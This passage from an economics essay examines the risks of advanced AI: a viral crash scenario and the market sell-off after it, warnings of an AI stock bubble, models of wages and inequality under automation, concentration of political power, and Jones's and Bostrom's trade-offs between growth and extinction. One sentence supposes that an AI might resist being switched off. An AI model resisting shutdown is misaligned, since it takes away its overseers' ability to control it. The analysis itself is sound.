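4. AI agents shop on people's behalf and avoid card fees and delivery apps. Companies also write their own software instead of buying it, so the firms that used to sell it lose revenue.
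5. Software companies default on their loans. Much of this lending is private credit, which comes from investment funds instead of banks. Longport's *From the "June 2028 Research Report"* describes how the losses then spread to life insurers and the mortgage market.
6. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

CitriniResearch published the memo on a Sunday, and shares in several companies it named fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported that American Express, DoorDash and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each fell more than 8% during the day. American Express closed down 7.2% and DoorDash 6.6%, according to The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street’s HALO Trade* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1%.

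The memo wasn't the only cause of the sell-off. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports that President Trump was replacing his tariffs at the time, and that Anthropic released a tool the same day for updating old banking software. IBM, which earns money from those systems, fell 13.2%. The fall in delivery and card companies is easier to trace to the memo, which described how AI agents would bypass them. Even so, their fall shows only that the memo worried investors, which is little evidence of whether its scenario is likely.

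Rebuttals followed within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, accused CitriniResearch of ignoring basic macroeconomics. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a companion memo by Bloch, starts from the same technology and reaches the opposite conclusion, although Bloch accepted that the pessimistic version was internally consistent. Whether the pessimistic version is consistent depends on the idea of "Ghost GDP".

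### Whether demand can stay short while output rises

GDP is the sum of what consumers ($C$), investing companies ($I$), the government ($G$) and foreigners ($X$) buy, minus imports ($M$):

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M$$

Unsold goods count as investment in inventories, but companies cut production once their warehouses fill up. So if consumers buy less and nobody else buys more, output falls rather than rising for two years.

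Suppose output is 100 and companies replace workers who earned 10. If workers spend 90% of their income and shareholders spend 40%, moving 10 from wages to profits lowers consumption by 5. Total spending stays the same if companies put 5 of their extra profits into data centres. In the scenario, companies do this by spending what they save on wages on computing power, and that money becomes the income of people who make chips and build data centres.

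For the United States, though, much of the money could go abroad. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that as much as three-quarters of the investment in a data centre goes on computing components, mostly from overseas. An American company that replaces an engineer with Taiwanese chips therefore moves demand from the United States to Taiwan. This could cause an American recession, but it would reduce world demand only if the Taiwanese saved the money.

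The loop does have brakes, although Invezz summarises the memo as describing one with "no natural brake". A loop like this runs away only if each round is bigger than the one before, which is also the condition for an explosion in AI research. If every dollar of lost spending leads to another 50 cents of lost spending, an initial loss of one dollar grows to a total of two dollars. Companies with falling sales also have less money for AI, which slows the loop. The central bank can support spending by cutting interest rates, and the government does so automatically by collecting less tax and paying out more unemployment benefit.

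These brakes sometimes fail. Interest rates can't fall far below zero, and lenders that have lost money may stop lending even to healthy companies. In the Great Depression, American output fell by more than a quarter in four years even though the factories were still there. Demand can therefore stay below what the economy is able to produce for years, but actual output then falls or stagnates. This makes the credit crisis the most plausible part of the scenario and "Ghost GDP" the least plausible. (The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario combines similar unemployment with a boom, but its model rules out a shortage of demand.)

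The labour market showed little sign of the crisis in 2026. Unemployment was 4.1% in July, and Hatzius's best guess is that it will be about the same in ten years. But the evidence has become somewhat more worrying. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman saw no statistically significant link between AI adoption and broad labour market outcomes. By October, the bank had found that, outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms use AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) also quotes Hatzius as saying that labour-market disruption is one of the main ways AI will eventually pay off, and that it has "negative near-term macroeconomic effects". So Goldman's optimistic forecast includes a mild form of the problem CitriniResearch describes.

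### Warnings about AI shares and debt

Central banks have worried more about a different crash, in which AI earns too little to justify what companies have spent on it. In December 2025, the Bank of England reported estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Newswav reports that large technology companies expected to fund about half of their spending with outside money, mostly by borrowing. According to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*, the Bank called the prices of many risky assets "materially stretched", especially those of AI companies, although British banks had passed its stress test.

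The Bank had become more worried by July 2026. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the Bank warned of a possible stock market bubble and of increasingly complex and opaque debt at AI companies. The Bank also questioned how large the productivity gains would be, when they would come, and whether companies could make money from AI. It found that leverage in equity markets, the use of borrowed money to buy shares, had increased significantly (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

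Debt matters because it spreads losses. If a company pays for a data centre out of its profits and the data centre earns nothing, its shareholders lose money. If it borrowed the money, its lenders may also lose, and may then stop lending to other borrowers. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money often have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

ARK is more relaxed. Its founder, Cathie Wood, says in a talk hosted by Interactive Brokers that technology and telecom investment is nearly as high, relative to GDP, as in the telecom bubble, when companies laid fibre-optic cable that mostly went unused. But a slide title in Winton's presentation describes share valuations as low. City AM reported in February 2026 that the S&P 500's price had recently passed 40 times its ten-year average earnings, a level it has rarely reached.

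Share prices did fall that autumn. PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank Warns AI Stock Selloff Threatens Dollar Safe-Haven Status* (2026) described an AI-driven market correction at the end of October. In early November, CBS News' *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was heading for its seventh daily loss in a row, the longest streak since February 2020. CitriniResearch had also put the market's peak in October 2026, but in its account mass layoffs caused the crash, and those hadn't happened. According to Lichtenberg, Hatzius wrote of growing doubts that the investment boom could last. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, went further, saying AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry.

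Investors can therefore lose money if AI works so well that workers lose their jobs, or if it doesn't work well enough to repay its costs. The second kind of crash could hurt consumers even without layoffs. Goldman estimates that gains on AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the previous year, and this effect would reverse if the shares kept falling. Long-term interest rates in rich countries have also risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, partly because of AI-linked borrowing. Hatzius expects the increase to lower GDP by a total of 0.6% if it lasts.

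### How to price in a crash

In 1988, the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that shares had earned so much more than safe government debt because investors wanted compensation for a small yearly chance of an economic disaster. Robert Barro tested the idea in 2006 with twentieth-century data from 35 countries. He counted as disasters any falls of at least 15% in output per person, and found that a country had about a 1.7% chance of entering one each year and that the average fall was 29%. Most of these disasters came from the world wars and the Great Depression.

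In the simplest version, consumption grows at rate $g$, and each year there is a chance $p$ that people lose a fraction $b$ of it. Expected growth is

$$(1+g)(1-pb) - 1$$

and certainty-equivalent growth is

$$(1+g)\left[1-p+p(1-b)^{1-\gamma}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}} - 1$$

where $\gamma$ is risk aversion. (At $\gamma = 1$, the factor after $(1+g)$ becomes $(1-b)^p$.)

If consumption grows 7% a year, with a 3% yearly chance of losing 30% of it, expected growth is 1.07 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.3) − 1, or about 6.0%. At a risk aversion of 3, the bracketed term is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.7⁻², or 1.031. Raising this to the power of −1/2 gives 0.985, and multiplying by 1.07 gives 1.054, so certainty-equivalent growth is about 5.4%.

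The crash lowers average growth by one percentage point, and by a further 0.7 points because people value extra money more after a loss. An extra dollar is worth 2.9 times as much to someone who has just lost 30% of their consumption. Insurance that paid out a dollar in a crash would pay an average of 3 cents a year, but people would value it at about 8 cents.

Larger losses make much more difference to certainty-equivalent growth than to the average:

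| Yearly risk, with 7% growth otherwise | Expected growth | Certainty equivalent, risk aversion 1 | Certainty equivalent, risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of losing 30% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| 6% chance of losing 30% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 3% chance of losing 50% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 3% chance of losing 70% | 4.8% | 3.2% | −6.3% |

In the last case, the economy still grows by 4.8% a year on average, but people with a risk aversion of 3 would be equally happy with consumption that was certain to shrink by 6.3% a year. If growth were 7% a year with a 3% yearly chance of losing 48% of consumption, they would value it no more than certain growth of 3%.

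The calculation assumes that losses are permanent, so growth returns to 7% after a crash but from a lower level. If consumption recovered completely after a year, the same 3% chance of losing 30% would be as bad for people as losing 1.5% of their consumption each year, which is less than three months' growth. If losses are permanent, the equivalent loss grows to 14% of consumption after ten years. Later research by Barro, Emi Nakamura and others found that countries typically recover about half of the initial fall, so most real disasters fall between these two cases.

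It also assumes that the danger returns every year, which gives a 26% chance of at least one crash in ten years. If the danger lasted only one year, certainty-equivalent growth over the decade would be 6.8% a year instead of 5.4%. But crashes may come close together, because heavy losses leave the financial system less able to absorb more. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warned that damage to the world economy made it more likely that several weaknesses would cause trouble at the same time. If the 30% losses always came in pairs, half as often, expected growth would be slightly higher, at 6.2%, but certainty-equivalent growth would fall from 5.4% to 4.5%.

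The same formula gives the level of risk that would cancel the gains in each forecast. At a risk aversion of 3, ARK's growth of 7% a year would be better than a safe 3% unless AI brought a yearly chance of more than 7.6% of permanently losing 30% of consumption. A 1.3% yearly chance of the same loss over the ten years would be enough to cancel Goldman's total gain of 7%.

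## Growth with concentrated income and power

An economy can grow rapidly without crashing and still leave most people no richer. This happens in growth models if machines replace workers, because the income workers used to earn goes to the machines' owners. Economists disagree about whether wages would fall, stagnate or rise. But in several of the main models, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero once machines can do every task, so how much people gain depends on what they own.

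### Why income follows ownership

Today, capital and labour are complements. An extra machine earns little if nobody is free to run it, so companies that add machines compete harder for workers, which raises wages. This is why labour has kept a fairly stable share of income while the capital stock has grown enormously.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, show what changes if machines can do everything workers do. The production function becomes a sum:

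$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here $A$ is what a unit of capital produces in a year and $B$ is what a worker produces in a year. Suppose capital and labour each produce 50 units, and owners reinvest enough for capital to grow by 10% a year. After 25 years, capital produces 542 units and labour still produces 50. The labour share has fallen from 50% to 8%, although wages have not fallen.

Wages stay constant in this example because machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If substitution is easy but imperfect (a finite elasticity of substitution above 1), Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise rapidly with output, even as labour's share of income goes to zero. Wages can also fall if robots become much more productive, because owners may then invest in robots instead of the equipment people work with, which makes those people less productive.

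### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs for each, assume that available computing power grows exponentially, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

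| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

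Once machines do all the work, output grows by 18% a year. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, a worker's wage falls by 64%, from 1.4 units of output to 0.5. By then an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital.

Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automating a task raises output, but it also sends workers to compete for the tasks that remain. Investment makes workers scarce again, because the new machines need people to do whatever machines can't. Korinek and Suh's formulas give these long-run results if the saving rate is constant and some tasks always remain:

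| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | Towards zero |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a collapse | Towards zero |

In Korinek and Suh's model, faster automation benefits workers up to a rate of about 9% a year, at which wages grow by 18%. Above that rate, investment can't keep up with automation. At 15%, wages still rise every year, but labour's share of output falls towards zero. Their proposition that the labour share tends to one in this range can't be right if output grows faster than wages. At 20%, wages collapse even though full automation is never reached.

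Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If minerals or another fixed resource earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage holds back investment. If machines also do research, better technology eventually raises wages again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't combine them, so the model doesn't show which would be larger.

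### Why Restrepo expects wages to hold up

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but equally pessimistic about the labour share. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

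In either kind of work, nobody can earn more for long than it would cost to have a computer do the job, so wages stop rising with output. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of today's computers. If AGI already existed and computing power doubled every year, labour and computers would earn equal amounts after about 16 years, and labour would earn 1% of income after 23.

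Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers left to set up a "no-AGI zone", they could produce what they produced before. Markets arrange production efficiently, so total output can't rise when these workers leave. They must therefore contribute and earn at least that much inside the AGI economy. Individuals can still lose, especially when machines take over the last task that uses a particular skill.

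Korinek and Suh's 64% fall does not contradict this, because workers in their model would need capital to set up a no-AGI zone, while workers in Restrepo's would not. Before AGI, Restrepo's economy runs on human skill alone. In Korinek and Suh's starting economy, machines already do 61% of tasks and make workers much more productive at the rest. Each worker uses 4.6 units of capital, and worker and capital together produce 2.1 units of output. After full automation, each unit of capital can earn 0.5 elsewhere, so a no-AGI zone that had to rent the same machines would go bankrupt, since the rent would cost 2.3 per worker.

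The two results therefore differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether workers need resources that other people own and that an automated economy would also use. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if they do, although he expects AGI to make land and energy more plentiful too. Nearly every job today uses equipment, buildings and energy, so Korinek and Suh's result seems more likely to apply to someone who owns nothing.

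Their model still has no poverty, because a single household owns all the capital and gets rich even as its wages collapse. A model can be used to study concentration only if it specifies who owns what.

### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, when investment by the rich raised wages and lowered returns. They expect his theory to become true once machines can operate without workers.

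Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which are of little use to an automated economy. Company shares, whose ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, would probably gain more. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

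The distribution of wealth stays stable only if everyone saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same return. If the rich save more or earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating, and faster growth speeds this up. Suppose the richest 1% own 30% of all wealth and save 90% of their income from it, while everyone else saves 60%. After 50 years, the richest group owns 47% of all wealth if capital earns 5% a year, and 85% if it earns 20%. Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep getting better returns, since many of the fastest-growing companies sell shares only to large private investors.

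Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and make their workers more productive. Each country's income would then depend mostly on how much capital it already had.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. Redistribution should be easier in one respect, because the government no longer has to preserve people's incentive to work. But capital can move. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. If owners reinvest returns of 5%, the second country will have twice as much capital as the first after about eight years, compared with two and a half years if returns are 18%. A tax on land would avoid this problem because land can't move, but natural resources account for no more than 5% of income today.

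### Whether the labour share really goes to zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labour share of zero is a "knife-edge" case. The capital share could rise from 30% to 70% and stay there. For it to reach 100%, capital has to keep growing forever, so the return must always cover depreciation and still leave savers enough to make waiting worthwhile. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If a $100,000 machine loses 30% of its value in a year and savers want 4%, it has to earn $34,000 that year.

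"Knife-edge" seems too strong, since any return above 34% would be enough. A machine that replaced a $50,000 worker would return well above that. Albrecht is right that land or energy could eventually push returns below the threshold. But in Trammell and Korinek's calculation with land earning 5% of income, the capital share still rises from 33% to 95%. For people who live on their wages, a labor share that fell to a very small level would hardly differ from one that tended to zero.

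Albrecht's objection to the capital tax is more convincing. As long as workers need machines, taxing machines hurts workers. For example, suppose capital earns a third of income, as in the standard production function, and savers require the same return after tax. A 50% tax on capital income shrinks the capital stock by 65% in the long run and lowers wages by 29%. If output was originally 100, workers lose 20 and the tax raises 12, so the government couldn't fully compensate them even if it gave them all the revenue.

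In the fully automated economy, output is a sum, so a worker produces $B$ regardless of the capital stock. The tax then slows growth, perhaps substantially, but doesn't lower wages. The two sides are therefore mostly describing different periods. Timing is difficult because a heavy capital tax could harm workers if it came too early, and owners might be powerful enough to block it if it came too late.

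### A boom of 32% that is worth 6%

Suppose ten owners receive 40 units of income between them and ninety workers receive 60. AI then raises the owners' income by 81% and leaves the workers' income unchanged, which is close to what happens to capital and labour income in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The owners now receive 72.4 units, and total income is 32.4% higher.

Only a tenth of the people gain, so average logarithmic utility rises by

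$$0.1 \times \ln(1.81) = 0.059$$

The boom is worth as much as a 6.1% rise for everybody. With a risk aversion of 2, it is worth as much as a rise of only 0.8% for everybody.

Transfers can recover most of the difference:

| Part of the owners' gain given to workers | Owners' income | Workers' income | Equivalent uniform gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +81% | 0 | 6% |
| A quarter | +61% | +14% | 18% |
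| Half | +41% | +27% | 28% |
| All | 0 | +54% | 47% |

Giving workers a quarter of the gain almost triples its value, and the owners remain 61% richer than before. The transfer would be worthwhile even if half of the money disappeared on the way, since the equivalent gain would still be 11%. A permanent tax on capital could cost more than this, because slower investment makes the loss grow every year. (Real people also don't divide neatly into owners and workers. Anyone with a pension fund is a bit of both.)

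### Whether governments would still need people

The table is based on the assumption that somebody will make the owners pay. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that this may become less likely even if AI never rebels and nobody stages a coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, employees and customers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, they need people less. Institutions that keep spending on people may lose out to others that don't, and each loss of influence makes it harder for people to resist the next.

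Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call a similar problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of countries whose governments are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of their work, warns mainly that society would have less reason to care about people in general, while those already in power would become more effective and harder to remove. It treats inequality between people as a lesser concern.

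None of this follows from the growth models above, which don't include a government whose behaviour could change. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have modelled part of it in their theory of democracy, where elites share power because the poor might otherwise revolt. Nobody has measured what happens to power-sharing when rulers need neither workers nor human soldiers.

Oil states are the closest real comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But even oil states need people to run the ministries and the army, so they are only a partial test of the argument.

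Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Trammell and Patel add that people who aren't needed for production can still have power, because they may be able to cause destruction. They think a society could keep power widely shared if it set out to, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym. The comparison is imperfect, because people don't need anyone else's permission to go to the gym, but an elite with robotic police could refuse to share power.

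The best objection may be that rulers could support everyone at little cost to themselves. If output were ten times today's, a 5% tax would raise revenue equal to half of today's GDP. Rulers would need only slight concern for other people, or slight fear of them, to keep everyone comfortable.

Competition between countries could make these transfers harder to sustain, however. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, capital produces half of its own value every year, so moving 5% of output from investment to consumption cuts growth from 18% to 15.5%. After 30 years, a rival that started at the same size and made no such transfer would have an economy about twice as large. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies in this way. Unless the larger economy threatened it, a country growing at 15.5% would have little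 reason to stop supporting its pensioners.

### What political instability has cost so far

Concentrated power could also reduce growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues warn in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that concentrated power could erode democracy and leave institutions less able to manage technological shocks. There is much evidence on how past instability affected growth, but none comes from an automated economy.

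The best-known study is *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (1996) by Alberto Alesina and three colleagues. They used data on 113 countries from 1950 to 1982 and defined instability as the likelihood that a government would collapse. Because instability can slow growth and slow growth can topple governments, they estimated both effects together. Growth was significantly lower in countries and periods where a collapse was likely.

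Later studies put numbers on the damage, though they measure different things:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Collier (1999) | Civil wars, 1960–1989 | Output per person falls 2.2% a year relative to peace |
| Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal (2003) | Basque Country | Terrorism lowered output per person by about 10% |
| Ari Aisen and Francisco José Veiga (2013) | Up to 169 countries, 1960–2004 | One more major cabinet change a year lowers growth by 2.4 points |
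| Acemoglu, Restrepo and two colleagues (2019) | 175 countries, 1960–2010 | Becoming a democracy raises output per person by about 20% over 25 years |

The estimate for cabinet changes is surprisingly large, given that some rich democracies replace their governments often and still prosper. Richard Jong-A-Pin (2009) sorted 25 indicators of instability into protests, political violence, turnover within a regime and instability of the regime itself, and found a robust effect on growth only for the last. Changes in the rules of politics therefore seem to matter more for growth than changes of minister. The estimate for democracy is equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

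Inequality may cause some of this instability. In another 1996 paper, Alesina and Roberto Perotti studied 71 countries from 1960 to 1985 and found that more unequal countries were less stable and invested less. This is the closest evidence that concentrated income could slow growth by causing instability. But incomes in those countries were far less concentrated than in Trammell and Patel's scenario, and almost everyone still lived by working.

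Instability could be more harmful in an automated economy because growth there depends on investment. Suppose sabotage and war destroy 2% of the capital stock every year. In a standard growth model of today's economy, output would be lower but would eventually grow at its old rate, which technology determines. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, growth would be one percentage point lower for as long as the destruction continued.

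Unrest could also become rarer. Strikes don't stop production that is done by machines, and a government with automated police may be almost impossible to overthrow. The regressions would then predict good growth for such a country because it was stable, even if most of its people had lost any say in how they lived. A GDP forecast that subtracted a few tenths of a percentage point for unrest would miss most of the harm.

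### Whether abundance would keep the peace

Richer countries have fewer civil wars. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) found, in data on 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, that each $1,000 less in income per person was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Something else could cause both poverty and war, so Edward Miguel and two colleagues (2004) studied changes in growth caused by rainfall in 41 African countries. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by half.

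Richer countries may be more peaceful because people with good jobs have more to lose by joining a rebellion, and because richer governments can afford better police. An AI boom would give governments more money for police but might eliminate the good jobs. The link between income and peace is also disputed. Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol (2010) found that it disappears after accounting for lasting differences between countries.

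Colombia offers a more precise test because it exports both coffee, which takes a lot of labour to produce, and oil, which takes little. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that violence rose in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell, and in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose. Higher coffee prices raised wages and made fighting less attractive, while higher oil prices mainly increased the money to fight over. An economy that runs on machines is more like the oil areas, so abundance is likely to prevent violence only if people receive a share of it.

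In the example of the ten owners and ninety workers, a 9.5% chance that the workers' income would halve is enough to cancel the value of the boom if there are no transfers. If workers receive half of the owners' gain, the chance has to be about 40%. But workers would struggle to secure such transfers once nobody needed their work.

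## Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Extinction, unlike a crash or a civil war, leaves nobody to rebuild. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for much faster growth. His answer depends mostly on how much rich people value extra consumption and on whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

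### How long to run the AI

Suppose consumption grows at a rate $g$ of 10% a year while an advanced AI is running, and there is a hazard $\delta$ of 1% a year that it kills everyone. Society chooses the number of years $T$ to run it. To keep the problem simple, Jones settles the whole gamble at once. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, and the survivors consume $c_0e^{gT}$ a year forever, where $c_0$ is today's consumption. Expected welfare is then proportional to

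$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Utility $u$ includes a constant for the value of being alive, and death counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption at the rate $g$, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also adds a risk $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$. Society should stop when the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

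The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption instead of six. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life is $6 + \ln c$ with logarithmic utility. For that value to reach 10, $\ln c$ has to rise to 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction during those 40 years is 33%.

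With a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is $7c - 1$, which rises much faster. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher than today and the total risk is 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, society stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

Jones works out the cases of a 1% and a 2% hazard. The same formulas give the other rows:

| Yearly hazard | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion 2 |
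|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% total risk | 27 years, 3% total risk |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 1 year, 1% |
| 2% | never start | never start |

At a 2% hazard, 10% growth divided by the hazard is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society never starts the AI. The cutoff hazard is about 1.7% (10% divided by 6) at any level of risk aversion.

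Logarithmic utility oddly implies that society accepts more total risk when the AI is safer per year, because it runs the AI for so much longer. At an annual extinction risk of 0.5%, society accepts a 50% chance of extinction to make everyone about 1.2 million times richer. Few people would want that trade, which is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for gains of this size.

Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years at a hazard rate of 1% but never to use it at 2%, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. The model also assumes that society can switch the AI off and keep the wealth, which may be impossible if the AI resists or the economy has come to depend on it.

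Jones's comparison also favors AI because the economy in this version doesn't grow without it. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off and lets the risk unfold over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, these changes shorten the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With a risk aversion of 2, society wouldn't start the AI unless it discounted the future by more than 7% a year.

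### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk of immediate extinction. Society either accepts that risk and adopts AI permanently, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model adds a 1% discount rate, net of births, to the death rate.

With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of utility, and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. An immediate jump from today's consumption to infinite consumption therefore raises the value of a year by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain.

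Total welfare is

$$W = \frac{7}{d} - \frac{1}{d+g}$$

where $d$ is the discount rate plus the death rate. Without AI, $d$ and $g$ are both 2%, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. The highest acceptable risk is the one that brings expected welfare with AI back down to 325. (Jones doesn't report the row with longer lives but ordinary growth, which follows from his formula.)

| Future | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
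|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no AI | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 2% growth, death rate halved | 438 | 26% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 467 | 30% |

Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by only about 2 percentage points. With a risk aversion of 3, the acceptable risk rises from 1.9% to 2.6%. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a risk aversion above 1.

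The low figures depend on utility having a ceiling near today's level. In slides for a November talk, Jones (2025) points out that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. That is convincing for more of the same goods, but AI might invent things people would want much more. Economists estimate risk aversion from choices among existing goods, usually over modest changes in income, so applying the estimate to a 55-fold increase is a guess. Still, a ceiling seems more plausible than people being willing to accept a 99% chance of extinction to become infinitely rich.

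### What longer lives are worth

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than infinite wealth does. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't in this model. Jones writes on a slide, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." A person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

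Nearly all of the 29% therefore comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, a 26% risk would still be acceptable. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 to 200 years. If growth were 10% but the death rate fell by only a tenth, the acceptable risk would be just under 10%.

The result also assumes that people can get this medicine only by accepting the extinction risk. If safer, specialised AI could halve the death rate by itself, welfare without the dangerous AI would already be 438. Adding 10% growth would then justify a risk of only 4.3%.

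Whether AI lengthens lives could therefore decide whether the risk is worth taking. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. With a risk aversion of 2, faster growth alone would not justify even a 5% risk, but faster growth together with a halved death rate would justify a 10% risk.

### Bostrom's argument for not waiting too long

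In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for warning about extinction, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His case rests almost entirely on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

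The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once, instead of never, therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

$$(1 - 0.97) \times 1400 \approx 40$$

This result relies on valuing a very distant year as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33% even without discounting. Bostrom also accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he includes versions in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many.

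The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. The best delay depends on the initial risk and on how much of the remaining risk safety work removes each year:

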